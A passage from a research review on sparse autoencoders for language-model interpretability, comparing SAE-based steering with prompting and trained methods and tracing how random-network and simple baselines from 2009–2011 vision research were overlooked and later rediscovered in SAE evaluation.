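The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the AxBench figures. Compared with their own unfiltered latents, selection raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. At the strictest threshold, SAEs beat the difference in means in both layers and ReFT-r1 in layer 31. They still score below prompting, LoReFT and LoRA in both layers, and below ReFT-r1 in layer 20.

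Even these comparisons favor the SAEs. The filter drops a concept if its latent scores too low, rather than finding a better latent for it, while the baselines' scores still cover all 500 concepts. A fair comparison would use prompting and ReFT-r1 scores from the remaining concepts only.

Arad and colleagues also used a different judge and averaged the ratings differently. They averaged each rating over five responses before taking the harmonic mean, whereas Wu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the ratings for each response. Suppose two responses both get 2 for fluency and relevance, but one gets 2 for the concept and the other gets 0. Scored separately, they get 2 and 0, an average of 1. Averaging the ratings first gives a concept rating of 1 and a score of 1.5. Averaging first can never give a lower score, which may help explain why even the unfiltered latents did so much better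 than in AxBench.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions instead. They matched latents to the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches on each site that also passed a minimum output score. For example, they labeled a latent "baseball" if it was active on many tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and on few elsewhere.

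With these labels, SAE steering in layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B scored about as high as AxBench's LoRA baseline on several sites, though still lower than prompting. But the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, and the new ones seem easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The rating for the concept alone is more informative. SAEs mostly closed the gap to prompting on that rating, which suggests the new labels describe what the latents do.

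Removing the output score from their selection made only a modest difference, which suggests that bad descriptions were a larger part of the problem than Arad and colleagues had thought, at least for common topics like these. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) shows that selection is still unsolved. None of the ranking methods it tests steadily improves results as more top-ranked latents are added, and some highly ranked latents have little effect or a negative one.

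### The ranking in 2026

Prompting is still the strongest general method. A few trained steering methods now make the model express the concept more strongly, but with more side effects. Steering with the difference in means performs much worse than these methods, and steering with SAEs usually performs worse still.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, outperformed prompting on AxBench with a steering method that imitates it. They found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, while most steering methods add the same vector at every token. Their method learns a vector for each layer and a rule that sets its strength at each token. It scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B, against 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, against 1.075 for prompting.

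However, AxBench measures damage only by relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models and added measures such as mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation-steering method, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage overall.

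The study also included a random control, a difference in means computed after shuffling the examples between the two groups. The same language model wrote both responses in each training pair, which removes the difference in writing style that may exist in AxBench. One table for Gemma-2-2B lists only methods that raised the combined score by at least 0.1. It includes the difference in means, but not the random control or either version of SAE steering.

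In two other comparisons, SAEs did much worse than the difference in means. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B to obey rules such as writing in lower case or in a single sentence. Prompting succeeded 89.9 per cent of the time, the difference in means 33.4 and an SAE latent 19.2. The SAE did slightly better than the difference in means at getting the model to decide correctly whether to use a tool, 46.3 per cent against 44.3, but prompting reached 65.7.

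The other comparison involves steering Llama-3.1-8B to answer in a chosen language. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report that a difference in means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. They caution that the two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) is an exception. It steers text towards levels of thinking used in education, such as "understand" and "create", by optimizing sparse features with gradient ascent instead of picking a latent. For "understand", it scored 0.950 on the AxBench scale, against 0.752 for a difference in means. But a dense version of the optimization scored 0.907, so most of the gain seems to come from the optimization rather than the sparse features.

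## What the cases share and why the comparison had to be repeated

The table lists the main comparisons from both periods. The gap shows how the random or simple version scored relative to the learned one.

| Study | Random or simple part | Measurement | Gap | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrett and colleagues, 2009 | Random filters | Caltech-101 accuracy | 0.8 points below sparse filters | The operations around the filters produce most of the score |
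| Saxe and colleagues, 2011 | Random filters | Grayscale CIFAR-10 accuracy | 6.3 points below trained filters | Training helps, but a poor architecture can cancel the gain |
| Coates and colleagues, 2011 | K-means | CIFAR-10 accuracy | 4.5 points above a sparse autoencoder | A simple learner with a good encoder is enough |
| Coates and Ng, 2011 | Randomly sampled patches | CIFAR-10 accuracy | 1.3 points below the best learned dictionary | The encoder matters more than learning the dictionary |
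| Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Classifier with random weights | Change in saliency maps | Hardly any for Guided Backpropagation | These maps can't show what training changed |
| Wieting and Kiela, 2019 | Untrained sentence encoders | Accuracy on ten language tasks | 1.7 points below InferSent | The word vectors produce most of the score |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Transformer with shuffled weights | Auto-interpretability score | Higher median than the trained network | The score favours single-token latents |
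| Karvonen and colleagues, 2024 | Chess network with random weights | Board reconstruction (F1) | 0.84 below the trained network | No tie, because the score requires the state of the board |
| Heap and colleagues, 2025 | Transformers with random weights | Fuzzing score | Within about 0.02 | A high average is not evidence of learned features |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025 | Linear probes and other standard classifiers | Detection of labelled concepts | No average gain from adding SAE probes | Detection doesn't require an SAE |
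| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Prompting | Steering score, from 0 to 2 | 0.88 above SAEs in one layer | Steering doesn't require an SAE |
| Korznikov and colleagues, 2026 | SAE with a random dictionary | Probing with one latent | 0.03 below a trained SAE | This score depends on the encoder alone |

When a random version scored close to a learned one, the two shared whatever produced most of the score. Jarrett and colleagues applied the same rectification and normalization after both random and learned filters. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, trained and random transformers both gave each token a consistent vector, which is enough to make many latents easy to describe. Random versions fell far behind when the task required more than the shared part could provide, such as telling 1,000 ImageNet categories apart or working out a chess position from a list of moves. Researchers usually have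 to run the baseline to find out how much the shared part can do.

### Covering a space and finding its features

Coates and Ng thought that a dictionary only has to cover the input space roughly, so that a good encoder always finds some suitable vectors. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE's encoder similarly learns to select from a large and nearly random dictionary.

A rough calculation shows that random directions cover the space of colour patches much better than the space of Gemma's activations. Among 1,600 random directions in the 108 dimensions of a colour patch, the closest to a given target typically has a cosine of about 0.3 with it. Among 73,728 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, the closest has a cosine of only about 0.09, even though this dictionary has about twice as many vectors per dimension. A single random vector is therefore a poor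 match for almost any direction in Gemma's activations, so a random SAE dictionary has to rely on sums of many vectors.

The best untrained dictionary of 2011 also contained real patches instead of noise. Korznikov and colleagues did not test the SAE counterpart, a dictionary of randomly chosen activation vectors. Bricken and colleagues did something similar during training, replacing the dictionary vectors of latents that had stopped being active with real activation vectors, preferably ones that the SAE reconstructed badly. This worked better than resetting the latents to random values, as the 2011 comparison of patches with noise would suggest. However, training continued to change the new vectors, so it's unclear how well sampled activations would do on their own.

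In these cases, a good design can also make up for less training. Saxe and colleagues found that some random networks beat trained networks with worse architectures. Korznikov and colleagues measured how well a language model still predicts text when an SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. On this measure, the Soft-Frozen Decoder came close to fully trained SAEs of the original ReLU design, and sometimes beat them. If the Soft-Frozen Decoder used one of the newer designs here, as it did in their main comparisons, that design may have compensated for the restricted training.

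But the two periods used their features for different purposes. The vision researchers wanted accurate classification, for which many different sets of features are equally good. Suppose z₁ detects dogs and z₂ detects night scenes, and someone replaces them with

a = z₁ + z₂ and b = z₁ − z₂.

A linear classifier loses nothing, because it can recover the dog feature as (a + b)/2. Yet neither a nor b stands for dogs. The same holds for any invertible matrix A, since

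w · z = (A⁻ᵀw) · (Az),

so a classifier with weights w on the original features has an exact equivalent on the mixed ones. A penalty on large weights can favour one version, but accuracy alone cannot identify the features.

The difference between z₁ and a is central for an SAE because researchers want to know which features the model itself uses. The tie between random patches and learned dictionaries answered the question that Coates and Ng had asked, and anyone who wanted an accurate classifier could use the method that needed less computation. A random SAE dictionary that scores well, however, does little to explain the model. It mainly shows that the score can't establish whether an SAE has found the model's features.

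### Visible in 2011, uncited in 2023

At least five reasons could explain why researchers had to repeat the comparison. Supervised networks may have made the older literature seem obsolete, and the change of goal may have made its findings seem irrelevant. Researchers had no ground truth, so they relied on scores that were easy to compute. An early control on a one-layer model may have seemed to settle the question. Interpretability researchers may also have had too little contact with older fields.

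The published record clearly documents the change of goal and the lack of ground truth. It also documents a divide between research communities, although mostly between groups that study language models. The evidence for the other two explanations is circumstantial.

The results attracted attention at the time, so obscurity is not a good explanation for why the comparison had to be repeated. *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011), a post on John Langford's machine learning blog, highlighted work by both Coates and Saxe. Durusau (2011), who recommended the post to readers of another blog, names Richard Socher as its author. Socher called it surprising that random weights could come close to the best results "without actually learning".

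Socher then remarked that "in most cases we do want to train these models eventually" and turned to training methods. Commenters on the post argued about optimization algorithms and did not discuss random weights. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests how a reader could admire the result without seeing it as a reason to run a control.

In 2012, a network trained on labels won the ImageNet competition, and vision researchers soon had little use for the methods that the 2011 baselines had called into question. This could explain why they also forgot the warning about those methods. If so, we would expect later researchers to return to sparse coding for its algorithms and overlook the earlier evaluations.

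The citations fit that expectation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) cites none of the vision experiments of 2009 to 2011, though it cites other work by three of the researchers who tested baselines in them. It cites two papers by Olshausen and Field, a 2006 paper on faster sparse coding by Honglak Lee, Andrew Ng and others, and a 2021 paper on dictionary learning in transformers that LeCun co-wrote. Ng also worked on the K-means, random-patch and random-weight studies, Lee on the K-means study, and LeCun on the random-filter study of 2009.

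The main text of the other founding SAE paper, by Bricken and colleagues, also cites classic dictionary-learning algorithms but none of the vision baselines. It refers readers to *Toy Models of Superposition* for a fuller discussion of related research.

The citations in the two founding papers show which literature each group built on, but not why they left other papers out. The researchers may have known a paper they didn't cite, and if they didn't know it, reading it might not have changed their experiments. Neither founding paper cites the 2018 saliency test in its main text, yet Bricken and colleagues ran a very similar control.

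### A new goal without ground truth

Cunningham and colleagues state the new goal precisely. They assume that each activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown network features gⱼ, and they want a dictionary that contains, for every gⱼ, some vector fₖ with

fₖ ≈ gⱼ.

Coates and Ng had set no such goal for image patches, so someone who knew their results in 2023 could reasonably have thought that a tie on classification accuracy had no bearing on that goal. But neither founding paper makes this argument, so whether anyone reasoned this way is conjecture.

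Nobody can check whether fₖ ≈ gⱼ in a real language model. Bricken and colleagues spent "quite some time" looking for one number that would show whether an SAE was working, and found nothing satisfactory. One idea was to prefer the SAE that minimized the total information in the codes and the remaining error. But this total could be lower for an SAE with hundreds of active latents per input than for a much sparser one, and it generally did not match which latents the researchers found interpretable.

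They ended up judging latents by eye, and also tracked the reconstruction error and how often each latent was active. Toy models with known features were crucial to their early progress. They wrote that better metrics would be very helpful.

Cunningham and colleagues mainly used an auto-interpretability score, and there was already a hint in their results that it could miss important differences. Dictionaries with fewer vectors than the activations had dimensions reconstructed the activations less accurately than larger dictionaries did, but their latents scored about as well.

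The researchers counted this in favour of large dictionaries, which could explain more of the activations with equally interpretable latents. Heap and colleagues later found that such scores could also stay high for untrained networks. The 2023 result could reflect either a good method or an insensitive score, and telling them apart requires a case where the score should fall.

Together, the change of goal and the lack of ground truth therefore best explain why the comparison had to be repeated. The change of goal made the old result look irrelevant. Without ground truth, researchers adopted proxy scores for the new goal. Very different dictionaries can do well on these scores, as they can on classification accuracy, so the old warning applied to the scores even though it did not apply directly to the goal.

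### A control with two messages

Bricken and colleagues anticipated the danger, so they trained an SAE on a shuffled network. They conclude in the main text that training creates richer structure, but they report the shuffled network's higher median score only in an appendix. There they add that the shuffled network's many single-token latents fit the hypothesis that dictionary learning finds features of the dataset instead of the transformer's own representations.

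The main text alone would have reassured a reader. Even Heap and colleagues' later summary of the 2023 scores fits the main text better than the appendix.

The main text also offers a different explanation for single-token latents in the trained network. Small dictionaries contained many latents that were active on every instance of one token. This puzzled the researchers because the network did not need to use its MLP layer for such a simple pattern. They concluded that each of these latents merged many features for the same token in different contexts, and that larger dictionaries would separate them.

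Larger dictionaries did contain such context-specific latents, so merged features probably account for some of the single-token latents. They can't account for all of them, because the shuffled network had even more single-token latents and had not learned to distinguish contexts.

It is harder to show that the 2023 control discouraged others from repeating it. At least two groups ran untrained-model controls in 2024, on board games and on proteins. Both compared latents with known labels, and both found that the trained network did clearly better. These results would have given readers little reason to distrust scores that don't use labels. This could plausibly explain the delay until 2025, but confirming it would take statements from researchers who considered a random-network control and decided against it.

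### Two communities studying the same models

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two communities that study the insides of language models. One grew out of natural language processing (NLP) and was publishing detailed analyses by 2016. The other, mechanistic interpretability, began in computer vision and drew many people who were worried about the risks of advanced AI. Until mid-2023, its members shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Popular guides for newcomers often started the subject's history in 2021 or 2022.

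NLP researchers complained that the newcomers, mechanistic researchers, were reinventing their methods. Yonatan Belinkov criticized one 2023 paper for ignoring about five years of earlier work, which Saphra and Wiegreffe say included direct precedents and improved baselines. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

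Stephen Casper had made a similar complaint from within AI safety in early 2023, before the founding SAE papers appeared. In a series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, he argued that interpretability researchers in AI safety were too isolated and had reinvented or renamed existing ideas.

Controls were among the methods the older community could offer. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that badly designed probes often seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. They consider SAEs a form of unsupervised probe that inherits many of the criticisms of probing. Their evidence for the divide comes largely from social media posts, which document the frustration well but don't measure how much earlier work the newcomers missed.

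Isolation from NLP is also a poor explanation for overlooking experiments in computer vision. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't discuss the vision baselines of 2009 to 2011 in their history either. They report that Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the new work from saliency maps, which were facing growing criticism, including from Adebayo and colleagues. Olah is also an author of the 2023 paper with the shuffled network. Researchers in both NLP and mechanistic interpretability were familiar with the idea of testing a method on a random network, though the separation between the fields may have kept some useful controls from being noticed.

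### Weak baselines in other fields

Researchers have neglected baselines even in fields with a stable goal and agreed measures of success. In 2019, Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 neural methods for recommending products or films in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often beat six of the seven. The other neural method beat these simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

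In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim found a similar problem in metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Papers had reported accuracies more than twice those of decade-old methods. When the three compared old and new methods under the same conditions, the improvement was marginal at best. Some earlier papers had given the new method a better network than its rivals, or had used the test data to decide when to stop training.

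Recommendation and metric learning both had correct answers to check against, so the absence of ground truth can't be the only reason weak baselines survive. A more general explanation is that researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and that each new paper compares itself mainly with the previous few. These studies support that explanation in both fields. The SAE probing results of 2025 look similar in one respect, since several apparent advantages of SAEs disappeared once the researchers improved the baseline.

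However, the general explanation fits probes and prompting better than it fits random controls, because researchers only have to include an untrained transformer in the comparison, and it can be competitive without careful tuning.

### The case that the lesson was never lost

One could object that researchers never forgot any of this. Work on random features continued outside interpretability. For example, *Being Shallow and Random is (almost) as Good as Being Deep and Thoughtful* (Sha, 2016) presented kernel methods as a serious rival to deep networks. Random networks served as controls for saliency maps in 2018 and for sentence encoders in 2019, and the sentence-encoder study cited some of the vision experiments.

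The founding SAE papers had baselines too. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features per method, comparing SAE latents with individual neurons, random directions, principal components and directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data are least like a bell curve. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the SAE latents were far easier to describe than the alternatives. In layer 4 they were only about as easy to describe as the ICA directions, and in the last layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. Individual dimensions of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions.

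They also ran a causal test on indirect object identification. Editing a few SAE latents changed the model's answer more effectively than editing the same number of principal components. A baseline dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which is good evidence that sparsity made the edits more precise.

Bricken and colleagues reported that their SAE preserved 79 per cent of the MLP layer's contribution to predicting text, measured against deleting the layer. They also warned that deletion might be "an especially bad baseline", so this percentage, one of their main results, was probably too high. In informal experiments, a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer reached similarly high percentages.

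These examples show that researchers had thought of baselines before 2025, but the random directions used in 2023 were a weak control. A random direction with its negative values set to zero can be active on about half of all tokens. An SAE latent is rarely active, and that alone may make it easier to describe. Cunningham and colleagues considered a related objection, that SAE latents can respond to only part of a direction, and report that this did not explain the latents' advantage.

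Korznikov and colleagues' Frozen Encoder is a stricter test, because its latents have random directions but are as sparse as trained ones. About 30 per cent of these random latents scored above 0.7 on a different auto-interpretability measure. This shows that random directions can look much more meaningful once they are sparse, but it doesn't refute the earlier result, because the two studies used different models and scores.

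SAE researchers seem to have adopted the random-network control from work on saliency maps. Heap and colleagues credit Adebayo and colleagues with the idea of using a random network as a null model. Their review of sparse dictionary learning cites a 2011 text on sparse autoencoders by Ng, but not the baseline experiments that Ng's group published the same year.

SAE researchers took longer to return to Coates and Ng's experiment, which separates the dictionary from the encoder. The closest counterpart, the Frozen Decoder, came only in 2026. Bricken and colleagues already had the idea behind it, describing their encoder as a low-compute approximation to a slower sparse coding algorithm. They used that idea to justify their SAE's design but did not combine a trained encoder with a random dictionary.
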